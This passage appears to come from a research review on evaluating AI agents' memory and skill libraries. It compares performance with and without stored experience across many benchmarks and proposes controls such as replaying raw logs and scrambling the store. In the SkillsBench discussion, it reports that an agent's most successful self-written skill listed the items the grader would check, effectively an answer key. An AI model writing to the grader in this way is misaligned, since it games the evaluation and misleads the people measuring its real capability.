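*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark on which Chen's rewritten skills performed worse, also compares skills from different authors. It contains 87 tasks in fields from finance to cybersecurity, each with skills that people wrote without reference to the task's answer. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering, at 11.6 points, where models already learn more from training. On one task, finding rivers at risk of flooding, agents passed 1.9% of the time without skills and 68.5% with a skill that named the standard statistical method.

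On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before it started the task. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, ran the same three-way comparison with a newer model on 83 of the tasks. The pass rates, in percent, were:

| Model and scaffold | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
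| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex (Tao and colleagues) | 45.5 | 42.9 | 56.4 |

Every agent did worse with self-written skills than with no skills. An earlier version of the benchmark found a smaller loss, 1.3 points on average according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The survey takes this to mean that models can't yet reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading.

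That conclusion doesn't apply to a deployed agent's library, because these agents wrote their skills before attempting anything. The skills could contain only what the model already knew, which a fresh instance also knows. Similarly, when Chen restored pieces of the original expert skills that repeated rewriting had lost, the pieces that helped most were those the models would not have written themselves. The support agent's refund program is valuable for the same reason, since no model could know about "adj2" without looking at the database.

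Li and colleagues read through a dozen runs to find out why the self-written skills did harm. In the Codex and Gemini runs, the agent usually didn't open them. In one Claude run, the agent spent its effort writing the skill and never delivered the file, although it had already produced a correct version while preparing. Another skill contained a false warning that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and both runs that used it submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The developers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading too. In the clearest success, the agent had written the skill in the test environment and listed the items the grader would check, so the skill was more like an answer key.

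Even when agents use their skills, the skills may not help. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of episodes, excluding one small model, but the skills rarely made them more accurate. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) separates failure to use a skill from failure of the skill itself by testing the agent with no skill, with the right skill chosen by a person, and with a whole library from which it must choose for itself. The gain from the first condition to the second is the most the skill can contribute, and the drop from the second to the third is what the agent loses by failing to find it. An evaluator could test the refund program in the same way, by withholding it, giving it to the agent with each refund ticket, or leaving it in the library as usual.

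Skills that agents refine by practising do much better than skills written in advance. Tao and colleagues' optimiser runs the agent with a draft skill, reads the record of its failures, writes one or two revisions, and keeps a revision only if an independent reviewer accepts it. It tries at most four revisions of each skill. GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of the tasks with the resulting skills, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills and 42.9% with skills written in advance. This is the strongest sign in these studies that skills become useful through experience, not just through being written down. But a verifier scored every practice run, and few deployed agents get feedback that reliable.

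An agent must also succeed at least once before it has a good procedure to save. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) finds that an agent's skills are strong on tasks where it already has a successful run to learn from, but that it never gets one on many difficult tasks. Where the skills did work, each reuse saved about 139,000 tokens compared with a human-written skill, so after roughly three uses the savings matched the tokens spent creating them.

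### Gains that hide losses

Agents that build libraries from their own runs often gain little on average. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), agents that repeatedly improve machine-learning code did 2.1% better on average with a library of their own lessons than with the skill writer and picker switched off. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a loss of 3.62 points for XSkill, an agent that works with images, when its developers removed its skill manager. Some published gains are far larger but include other changes. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that ASPIRE, an agent that programs robots, went from 14% to 62% success when its developers added a skill library together with an engine that records each run and retests repairs. The library's share of that gain is unknown.

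Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, broke the average down into tasks that agents newly solved and tasks that they newly failed. They gave three agents 486 office tasks each, which involved either answering questions from US Treasury documents or editing spreadsheets. Each agent first attempted the tasks without skills. An analyst then identified recurring causes of failure in the records, and three skill-writing tools each used these to write a library. The agents attempted the tasks again with each library, for a total of 5,832 runs.

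Across all the libraries, agents solved 553 tasks they had failed without skills but failed 324 that they had solved without them, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Three of the 18 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All three came from Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on spreadsheets, where the pass rate rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%.

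The effect of the libraries could be smaller or larger than these counts suggest. The agents were tested on the same tasks whose failures had supplied the lessons, which probably inflates the gains. Tank and Nama also ran each condition only once, so some of the changes come from a model answering differently the second time. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex opened a skill file on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet across the three libraries it gained 88 tasks and lost 73. A second run without any skills might have given much the same result.

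Some of the losses have an identifiable cause. One question asked how much US public-works spending changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 read the 1934 figure correctly as 549 and answered 142. With a library, it followed a general procedure for navigating the documents, read 949 instead, and answered 542. Both subtractions were correct. Tank and Nama assigned 59 of the 81 regressions on Treasury questions to this kind of error, in which a skill leads the agent to the wrong input. One author made all the assignments, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

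A skill can also affect an agent that never opens it, because its name and short description stay in the prompt. On a question about customs duties, Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly without skills and gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, though it opened none of the skills. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and Tank and Nama think this shifted its choice of figures. They recommend testing an agent with no library, with the descriptions alone, and with the full skills. Blocking a fresh instance's access to the refund program therefore isn't enough if its prompt still lists a skill for "refunds in table adj2".

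The same skill can help on some tasks and hurt on others by similar amounts. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) estimates the effect of individual skills on GPT-5.1 in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. One skill told the agent to check that names in a note matched its contacts before requesting money. Its average effect was −0.03, but it had an effect of +0.50 on tasks that involved splitting shared expenses, because the names were ambiguous, and −0.67 on tasks within a single app, because the agent searched contacts it didn't need. An evaluator who reported only the average would conclude that the agent had learned nothing from the skill. Hiding skills task by task, according to their predicted effect, improved the agent's score by 10.7%, more than any other change in the study.

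## What does the comparison show for recent agents?

A skill library is only part of what an agent stores. Since late 2025, researchers have also compared agents with and without their whole memory, using stronger models and a wider range of tasks. The gain varies widely between models and tasks, and in some of these tests memory made the agent worse.

### Twelve systems on Continual Learning Bench

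Continual Learning Bench is the broadest of these tests. Its 301 problems are divided among six sequences, five of which appeared earlier (database, poker, coding, radio and disease), while the sixth covers sales forecasting. Asawa and colleagues ran twelve systems through all six sequences, nearly always five times each, on models released between December 2025 and April 2026.

The simplest system keeps its whole conversation in the context window, so the model can see every earlier problem and result. In the notepad system, the model updates a set of notes at each turn and the scaffold puts them into the next prompt. Mem0 retrieves the ten stored memories most relevant to the current step, and ACE uses its playbook. Claude Code and Codex work through each sequence in one long conversation, which they compact as it grows. The table gives nine of the twelve results. Reward and gain are normalized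 and averaged over the six domains, and cost is for one run through all six.

| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Whole conversation | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole conversation | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
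| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole conversation | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation, closed about a quarter of the gap between its score without memory and a perfect score. A perfect score is a harsh standard. In the database sequence, for example, the agent would have to answer every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about a database it has never seen.

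Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation in context outperforms systems built to manage memory. ACE supports this most clearly, since it cost more than three times as much as the plain conversation with the same model and gained less than half as much. The notepad also gained less than the plain conversation with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it gained more, 9.4% against 6.2%. Mem0 matched the plain conversation on gain at the same cost, and the margins of error are too wide to show which earned more reward. The conclusion is also based on sequences of at most 120 problems. A support agent with six months of tickets can't keep them all in its context window, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may run longer than their sequences.

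The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of memory system. With the whole conversation in context, the gain ranged from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not reliably learn more. Opus 4.7, Anthropic's larger model, gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet 4.6. The small, cheap Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Gain by domain

The results behind these averages differ greatly across the six domains. The next table shows each system's published gain in each domain divided by its headroom there. All three systems run on Sonnet 4.6, so they differ only in the scaffold and how it keeps experience.

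| Domain | Whole conversation | Claude Code | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| Databases | 25% | 44% | 11% |
| Radio scans | 24% | 35% | 23% |
| Coding | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Disease studies | 7% | −13% | 16% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% |

Sales forecasting contributes almost half of the winning system's average, which would fall from 25% to 16% without it. In this sequence, the agent forecasts demand at three furniture stores, but each year it receives the past year's sales from only one of them, and the company's data warehouse discards older records. An experienced agent can save the records and fit a model to several years of data from all three stores, while a fresh one has one year of data from one store. Memory helps so much here because nothing else preserves the information. By contrast, the support agent's note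 on "adj2" saves it some queries, but a fresh instance can still find the table. If a customer mentioned something by phone and nobody else wrote it down, only the agent's memory would have it.

No system learned much from the disease studies. In one run, on the fifteenth of twenty studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients but could not identify 28 of them from that study's data. It had seen the missing variables in earlier studies, and its notes held relevant evidence, but it didn't use them. Instead, it decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other study and submitted the same three numbers for all of them.

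Agents also gave too much weight to their latest result. In the sales sequence, one agent concluded it had overestimated New York's demand for king-size bed frames and forecast flat sales for the next five years. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Asawa and colleagues classify this as a failure of stability, because a single round of feedback outweighed all the agent's earlier conclusions about long-run demand.

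Sonnet 4.6 did worse at poker when it kept notes. Over 120 hands, it won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it played each hand afresh, and 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponent's style changes four times during the sequence. A note not to bluff, written against a player who calls every bet, would be poor advice against a player who folds weak hands. Outdated notes probably explain part of the gap, but they can't explain all of it, since the same model played slightly better with its whole conversation in view than it did without memory.

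The comparison covers twelve systems in six domains. In 16 of the 72 cases, the agent did worse with its experience than without it. All 16 were in poker, coding and the disease studies, while every system gained from experience in the database, radio and sales sequences. Seven of the losses are more than twice their standard error, but the standard errors don't include variation in the fresh run, which was done only once.

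### Good gain, poor reward

The notepad system with Sonnet 4.6 closed 18.2% of its headroom, but its normalized reward, measured from GPT-5.4 without memory, was only 3.5%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the disease studies. Their score measures how much better the agent's estimates are than a flat average for the whole study, so it can be negative. Over the twenty studies, the notepad agent totalled −1.58 without its experience and −0.78 with it. That counts as a gain of 16%, but submitting the study average every time would have scored higher, at zero. The agent's normalized reward on these studies was −79%. Without the disease studies, its average gain is 19% and its average reward is 20%.

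The −1.58 is odd because Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 on the same studies with neither notepad nor memory, and an empty notepad ought to make little difference. Either maintaining the notepad distracted the model, or the one baseline run went unusually badly. In either case, part of this gain would only make up for a low baseline, so an evaluator should also compare the fresh instance with the plain model.

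### The same database with newer models

The models in these tables are no longer current. Anthropic ran the database sequence on its later models, with and without a memory directory. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean account of the research, gives the mean rewards, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Share of headroom |
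|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

If every answer were correct, Opus 5.5 would be using about five exploratory queries per question without memory and two to three with it. In the earlier tests, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but Opus 5 with no experience of the database did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 after learning it.

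Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the score without memory rose by 0.09 and the score with memory by less than 0.02. The newer model gained less from memory because it could do more without the notes. A company that measured a gain of 0.26 with Opus 5 and kept quoting it after the upgrade would overstate the value of its notes by about 40%.

Changing the model can also raise the gain. 机器之心 reported that Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files far less often than Sonnet 5. The added prompt line that nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score is probably the one behind Lorica's figures, which show an older model rising from 0.364 to 0.641. If these are scores on the database questions, as they appear to be, the right instructions raised the older model's score by 0.277, more than the whole memory directory raised Opus 5.5's.

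So a new model may use its notes better, which raises the gain from memory, and also need them less, which lowers it. The old measurement doesn't predict which effect will be larger. Lorica also notes that stronger models often managed their memory better with broad goals than with detailed rules, so a prompt that helped Sonnet 4.6 could hold back its successor. After an upgrade, the company with the support agent would have to run both instances again with the prompt it intends to use.

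### What the newer models wrote down

The Pokémon Red trials show how note-taking has changed, though they don't measure a gain. According to Lorica, the older model had 413 files, while the newer one had only a handful. The newer model saved plans and rules that it had tested, and left out information already visible on the screen.

Anthropic also looked at how memory is organised. On 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a search tool and a wiki (a set of linked pages sorted by topic), and 53% with search alone. On questions about mergers, which required combining facts from several documents, Lorica reports 87% with a wiki and 73% without. 박 reports no clear benefit on questions where searching for a single document was usually enough. Building and maintaining the wiki takes extra computation in every case. Like the Voyager ablation, the comparison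 removes only one layer of a memory system, so these differences are weak evidence of what an agent would lose without any memory.

Agents that share a memory can also damage it. In a contract analysis task, agents that updated one table at the same time preserved only 41 of the 57 required facts, according to Lorica. A rebuilt version that gave each contract its own page and quoted the terms word for word captured all 57. A test that wiped the shared table would measure the value of a memory with 16 facts missing, so a low gain would reflect how the agents wrote to it as well as what they had learned.

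### Memory systems that barely beat their baseline

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing benchmarks into streams of tasks. After each task, the agent learns whether its answer was correct and updates its memory. The researchers tested a baseline without memory and thirteen other methods with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on competition mathematics, science and other academic questions, and calls to software tools. The baseline scored 0.54 on average. Eight of the other methods scored higher (six of them by only 0.01 or 0.02), one tied, and four scored lower.

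ExpRAG, one of the simplest memory methods, was the most successful. It stores each past task with its answer and result, and puts the ones most similar to the current task into the prompt. It averaged 0.59, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.70 against the baseline's 0.55. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures, averaged 0.48. A version of Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the GPQA score to 0.62 but cut the philosophy score from 0.78 to 0.60.

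The effect of a method also changed with the model. ReAct, the prompting method used as ExpeL's control, adds no stored procedures, yet it tied with the baseline on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fell 22 points below it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wei and colleagues describe the improvements from their evolving-memory methods as consistent but moderate on these single-answer tasks. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The mathematics competition has 30 problems a year, so the best method's lead on the 2024 set, 0.27 against 0.17, is three problems.

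The streams also consist of questions originally written as separate items, so they may have left little to learn, like the naive streams of Shu and colleagues. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works on one company's database every day.

The contents of the memory also matter. *ArcMemo* (2025) describes a memory for ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. It stores individual concepts instead of whole solutions, on the reasoning that a solution is tied to its original puzzle while a concept can recur in many others. The score rose from 55.17 without memory to 59.33 with it, and this was the only design tested that beat the memoryless baseline at every level of computing effort.

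theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that software engineering agents got no benefit from searching the transcripts of their earlier sessions, as long as they had other forms of context. The post is a practitioner's summary with no published experiment behind it, but its conclusion went against the author's interest, since theahura's company had built a product on the idea that transcripts were valuable. By contrast, Kumar finds that agents do best by querying their own logs. The two findings may not conflict, because Kumar's ranking comes from memory benchmarks, which are designed so that the answer is somewhere in the log. In a code repository, much of what an agent learned in an earlier session is already in the code.

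The gain is larger and more practical when new work can reuse pieces of past work. Du (2026), in *MEM-SQL*, tested six models on 1,600 requests for database queries, each related to one or more of 823 earlier queries that people or programs had verified. Without that history, the models produced a correct query 37.1% of the time on average. With MEM-SQL, which stores whole queries, reusable fragments, and links between business terms and database columns, they reached 50.0% and used 76.6% fewer input tokens.

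MEM-SQL also has the model consult the database's layout only when the stored material is not enough. This change to the scaffold accounts for part of the savings, so the 12.9 points and the token figure don't measure memory alone. The system struggled with requests that needed several earlier queries at once, answering 29.7% of them accurately, compared with 56.7% at the other end of the range. The support agent would have the same difficulty with a ticket that involved both a refund and a merged account, even with a good note on each.

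### What the memoryless arm shows by itself

Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes a benchmark of 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. The agent talks to a simulated customer and works with a simulated company database, and the evaluator checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The published results cover only agents without memory. GPT-5.1, given strong prompts and full access to its tools, completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably. It succeeded in all five attempts on only about 30% of the travel tasks.

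That inconsistency can distort any comparison. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would pass all five attempts on only about a third of them. If an evaluator ran such an agent once with memory and once without, and memory made no difference, about 16% of the tasks would go from failure to success and another 16% would go the other way. Counting only the newly solved tasks would make memory look helpful when the changes were due to chance. Repeated runs address this problem, and five per task is a reasonable number.

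Microsoft expects memory to reduce the inconsistency, which is plausible for some failures. An agent that has once checked the eligibility rules in the right order could save the procedure and follow it next time. But if the agent already knows the procedure and sometimes skips a step, a saved copy may not help. The baseline can't distinguish between these cases. It will also become outdated as models improve, because a better model may follow company policies more reliably without notes, leaving a memory system less room to show a gain.

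Continual-ARC mixes recurring puzzles with ones the agent has never seen, and deducts points for human feedback. This separates reusing solutions from solving new puzzles, which a single average would combine. Lorica notes that an agent can save a tested procedure and solve a recurring puzzle more efficiently without getting any better at unfamiliar ones. The strongest result on unseen puzzles came from training a 9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, with guidance from a stronger model. When two users shared the learning model, its success rate rose from about 18% to 62%.

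This gain is in the weights, so the fresh instance would have to be the model as it was before training. Some of the 44 points came from learning to operate the agent framework, so the model's improvement at puzzles was smaller than 44 points.

### When the facts change

In all of these tests some stored knowledge was merely useless. Stored knowledge that has become false is more dangerous, because an agent that trusts it does the wrong thing when it might otherwise have looked. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, call this memory pollution and measure it against an agent with no memory:

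pollution = (success without memory − success with memory) ÷ success without memory

A positive pollution value means that memory has made the agent worse. In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses a tool for a type of task. Early on, one choice works and the agent can record it. Later the rules change without warning and the recorded choice fails. The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with different random starting points. During the full reversal, the agent without memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. An agent with append-only memory, which adds new entries and never removes old ones, succeeded 21.0% of the time, which gives a pollution of 0.32. When the test used real files and programs, the success rates were almost identical, at 29.8% and 20.3%.

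A memory that overwrote each entry with the latest success also scored 21.0%. It recorded only choices that had worked, so an agent that kept following an old entry kept failing and never had a success to replace it with.

TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, records failures too. Each entry has a key for what it concerns and a count of the times that later evidence supported or contradicted it. From these, TEPA estimates how reliable the entry is:

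(supports + 1) ÷ (supports + contradictions + 2)

Once an entry has at least five observations, TEPA withdraws it if the estimate falls below 0.3. Under that rule alone, an entry with ten supports would need 25 contradictions before it was withdrawn. A second rule withdraws an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, whatever its earlier record. Withdrawn entries stay in an archive for auditors, but the agent no longer retrieves them. With both rules, the agent succeeded 95.0% of the time during the reversal.

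Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when an agent with outdated memory does worse than one with no memory, which is ξη > *b*. Here ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves a false entry, η is the probability that it then follows the entry, and *b* is the benefit of everything in memory that is still true. Suppose the support agent retrieves an outdated note on 60% of its tickets and follows it half the time. The note then causes errors on 30% of tickets, so the rest of its memory has to improve results by more than 30 percentage points for the agent to do better than it would with no memory.

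The 95% figure somewhat overstates what TEPA would achieve with a real language model, because the researchers replaced the model with fixed rules to keep its random variation out of the results. A real model might notice that a tool has failed and try another, which would lower η. It might also ignore a correct memory. Mishra (2026) tested real models in *When Does Memory Help?* and found that, after a fact had changed, agents acted on a correctly retrieved value only 55% of the time.

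Mishra built tasks that an agent can't complete without a fact from an earlier session, and used an automated check to confirm that the fact did not leak any other way. Agents succeeded 0% of the time without memory and 55% to 100% of the time with it. When the facts had since changed, success depended on the kind of memory. Systems that searched stored text by similarity of meaning scored from 30% to 95%, depending on the model, and the same system could differ by 45 points between repeated runs. Systems that corrected an entry when new information arrived scored between 70% and 100%. Most of the runs used models that are now old, but the pattern was the same in a smaller check with Sonnet 5. Changing only the memory system moved success by as much as 60 points, so the gain from memory depends on the memory system as well as the agent's model.

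Continual Learning Bench provides a less extreme case of stale memory. Halfway through the database sequence, the migration adds a column of updated electronics prices and leaves the old column in place, so a query that follows an old note still runs but returns the wrong price. The migration also splits some dates into separate year and month columns and blanks out 30% of the original values. All twelve systems still had a positive gain over the whole sequence. The first twenty questions came before the migration, and much of what the agents knew about the other tables remained true afterwards. In terms of the TEPA condition, *b* was large enough to outweigh ξη.

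The support agent's gain could turn negative when the company moves its refunds out of "adj2". If the company deletes the old table, the agent's first query fails and it searches again, losing a step or two. If the company keeps the old table, the query still runs, and the agent confidently tells customers that they have no refund. A fresh instance would have to look for the refunds and might well find the new table. An evaluator who had measured the gain a week earlier, on the same model and tickets, would have found the notes helpful.

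## Does the difference measure learning?

Agent A, one of the two invented support agents, resolves 62 of 100 tickets with its memory store and 50 without it. The gain of 0.12 could come from the lessons in the store, but there are other possible explanations. The store makes the prompt longer, which can change how a model behaves whatever the added text contains. It may also hold the answers to some of the test tickets. And in many memory systems a model writes advice about the task before the agent acts, so the experienced instance gets a second look at each problem. Evaluators separate these explanations by testing more instances, each with something else in place of the store.

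Choosing tickets carefully keeps the agent from reusing most stored answers, but a returning customer may ask the same thing again, even in tickets that arrived after the freeze. In *Continual-ARC*, every puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of numbers into another. When a puzzle comes back, the agent gets a new starting grid, so it can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. An evaluator can do the same with support tickets by changing the customer, the amount and the date.

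### Replaying the raw logs

To find out what the note-taking contributes, the evaluator gives a third instance the agent's raw logs instead of its notes. The scaffold searches old sessions and copies the closest ones into the prompt word for word. The instance has none of the notes, summaries or programs that the agent made from those sessions. Suppose it resolves 60 of Agent A's 100 tickets:

| Instance | Score | Added |
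|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.50 | |
| Raw logs | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Full memory | 0.62 | 0.02 |

Having some record of past work adds 0.10 to the share of tickets resolved, and distilling that record into notes adds only 0.02 more. The 0.10 still counts as learning in Mitchell's sense, because the logs are the agent's experience. But a company that pays a model to write and tidy notes every night gets two more resolved tickets per hundred than it would with the logs, and even that gain is uncertain. If the agent resolves eight tickets only with the notes and six only with the logs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.09.

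Distilling may still be worth paying for when it doesn't raise the score. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) condensed the records of past coding runs, each 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long, into documents of about 270 tokens. Given these documents, and a short excerpt from the old run when it got stuck, their agent cost 17% less per task than with no memory.

*Continual-ARC* includes a similar baseline, which stores worked examples without notes. The agent can submit an answer or ask for an example of the hidden rule. Each wrong answer or example adds one penalty point, and an unsolved puzzle counts as the full budget of sixteen. The baseline saves the examples the agent has requested and shows them again without penalty when the puzzle returns. After 200 puzzles built on 25 rules, the researchers froze each system and tested it on new grids for the same rules. The saved examples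 reduced penalty points by 37% with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and by 44% with the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

They also ran both models in prime-agent, a scaffold in which the agent can write whatever notes it likes. GLM with its memory spent 25% less over three runs than a wiped copy, while memory made no measurable difference to Qwen's spending. An evaluator who ran only GLM in prime-agent would have found a real gain from memory but would not have learned that old examples give a larger one.

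The raw-log instance can also be too weak a baseline, because long logs distract models. In *ADAMEM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that puts whole past attempts into the prompt. On ALFWorld's household tasks, its success rate fell from 52.1% to 47.8% as it retrieved more attempts. On WebShop, a single past attempt lowered the score from 71.4 without memory to 65.4. Notes would look valuable beside an instance distracted by its logs, so the evaluator should try several amounts of log and compare the notes with whichever amount works best.

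### Scrambling the store

Another control keeps the memory's headings, length and position in the prompt but replaces its contents. If the score stays the same, the agent wasn't relying on the original contents.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this to four agents, including ExpeL, which a different team had built. They altered raw experience, the step-by-step record of a past attempt, separately from condensed experience, the rules or summaries that a model drew from such records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the condensed rules, corrupted some of the words, or replaced the rules with irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols.

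Changing the raw records usually hurt performance a lot, while changing the condensed rules mostly didn't. One of the four agents, G-Memory, is a memory shared by several cooperating agents. With the model Qwen3-235B, it completed 78.4% of 134 ALFWorld tasks when its memory was intact and 77.6%, one task fewer, when symbols replaced the rules. Emptying the records of the agents' own earlier attempts lowered success by 6.8 points, or nine tasks. Replacing a set of curated examples with unrelated records lowered it by 30.6 points, but people had chosen those examples in advance, so they belong to the scaffold and the drop is not evidence of what the agents learned. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the agents' own records cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

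If scrambled records do harm, the drop in an agent's score after scrambling overstates how much the intact records helped. A shuffled record shows actions in an order that can't work, and an agent that imitates it may do worse than one with no record. The evaluator therefore also needs the fresh instance's score. The gain from the records is the intact-memory score minus the fresh instance's score, and any further drop with scrambled records is damage from bad examples.

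ReasoningBank, another of the four agents, stores only condensed strategies, so raw records can't be overshadowing them. Zhao and colleagues ran it on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Deleting the strategies lowered success on all four kinds of site. Corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols, made little difference and sometimes raised the score slightly. The pattern held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models. Comparing the agent only with a wiped copy would therefore have shown a gain that seemed to come from its lessons, although meaningless text in their place did roughly as well.

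Zhao and colleagues attribute the result partly to the rules, which are often vague. The example they print is a rule to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous, and to refine the search when it keeps returning unrelated pages. A capable model would do this anyway, so losing the advice barely affects its performance. The study is therefore strong evidence against crediting gains to generic advice, but only weak evidence about facts specific to one workplace, such as the name "adj2".

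The corruption test is also milder than it sounds. In the printed example, error markers replace a few words and the rules remain easy to follow, so the score may be unchanged only because the model still understood them. The irrelevant text and the symbols are better tests because they contain nothing useful.

On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, scrambling either kind of experience made little difference. ExpeL with Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on the first set with its memory intact, and 63 to 65 with any part of it scrambled. On the second set it answered 48 correctly, and 43 to 47 after scrambling. Zhao and colleagues think the model's own knowledge was enough for such questions.

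For Agent A, the evaluator could substitute another company's support notes, cut to the same length. If the agent resolves 51 tickets with them, 0.11 of its gain depends on what its own notes contain. If it resolves 60, nearly all of the gain comes from something else, such as general ticket-handling advice found in both companies' notes. Replacing "adj2" with the name of a different real table would instead test whether the agent trusts its notes. A score below the fresh instance's would show that it does, but wouldn't measure how much the true notes help.

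### The memory step without a memory

The remaining control still has a model write advice, but without stored experience. Two studies that used this control got opposite results.

Zhang and colleagues built AdaMEM, an agent that looks up similar moments in 1,596 successful past attempts and has the model write a short strategy from them before it acts. For the ablation they made it write a new strategy at every step, using the small model Qwen3-4B on 140 ALFWorld tasks:

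| Version | Past attempts | Strategies | Tasks completed | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdaMEM | yes | yes | 65.5% | 6,000 |
| Records only | yes | no | 59.3% | 3,800 |
| Strategies only | no | yes | 34.8% | 3,900 |
| No memory | no | no | 45.2% | 2,100 |

The records of past attempts alone accounted for 14.1 of the 20.3 points that the full system added. Adding strategies written from those records accounted for the other 6.2, though the records-only score had a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs. The records-only and strategies-only versions used almost the same number of tokens but scored 24.5 points apart, so extra text and computation can't explain the benefit of the records.

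Strategies written without any records made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory. Zhang and colleagues read some of these strategies and found that they were often invented from a misreading of what the environment had returned. An evaluator who built the fresh instance by emptying AdaMEM's store but left the strategy step running would get a fresh score of 34.8% and a gain of 30.7 points. About a third of that gain would only make up for the harm the step does when it has no records.

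The opposite result comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*. At Meta, they ran a second model beside a working agent to keep a bank of facts about the task in progress and to insert a reminder when one seemed useful. In the injection-only version, the second model had no bank and wrote its reminders from the recent conversation alone. They tested both versions on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent was Sonnet 4.5, and the model writing the reminders was the stronger Opus 4.6. These are the shares of tasks passed, in percent:

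| Version | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All 278 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Reminders with a bank | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |

Over all 278 tasks, reminders without a bank gained 5.8 of the 6.2 points that the full system gained, so the bank added only one task. Wu and colleagues report 61.8% for the full system in their main results, so its score varies by more than the bank appears to add. They prefer an average that counts the three domains equally, which puts the full system ahead by 64.3% to 61.0%. The full system passed eight more airline tasks, but the version without a bank passed ten more telecom tasks, so the case for the bank depends on which kind of conversation the company handles most.

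The two results probably differ because of which model gave the advice. In AdaMEM a small model advised itself, while at Meta a strong model advised a weaker one. When Opus 4.6 was both agent and adviser, the full system's gain fell from 6.8 points to 2.5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a memory step is neutral, or predict whether it will help or hurt, without running it on an empty store.

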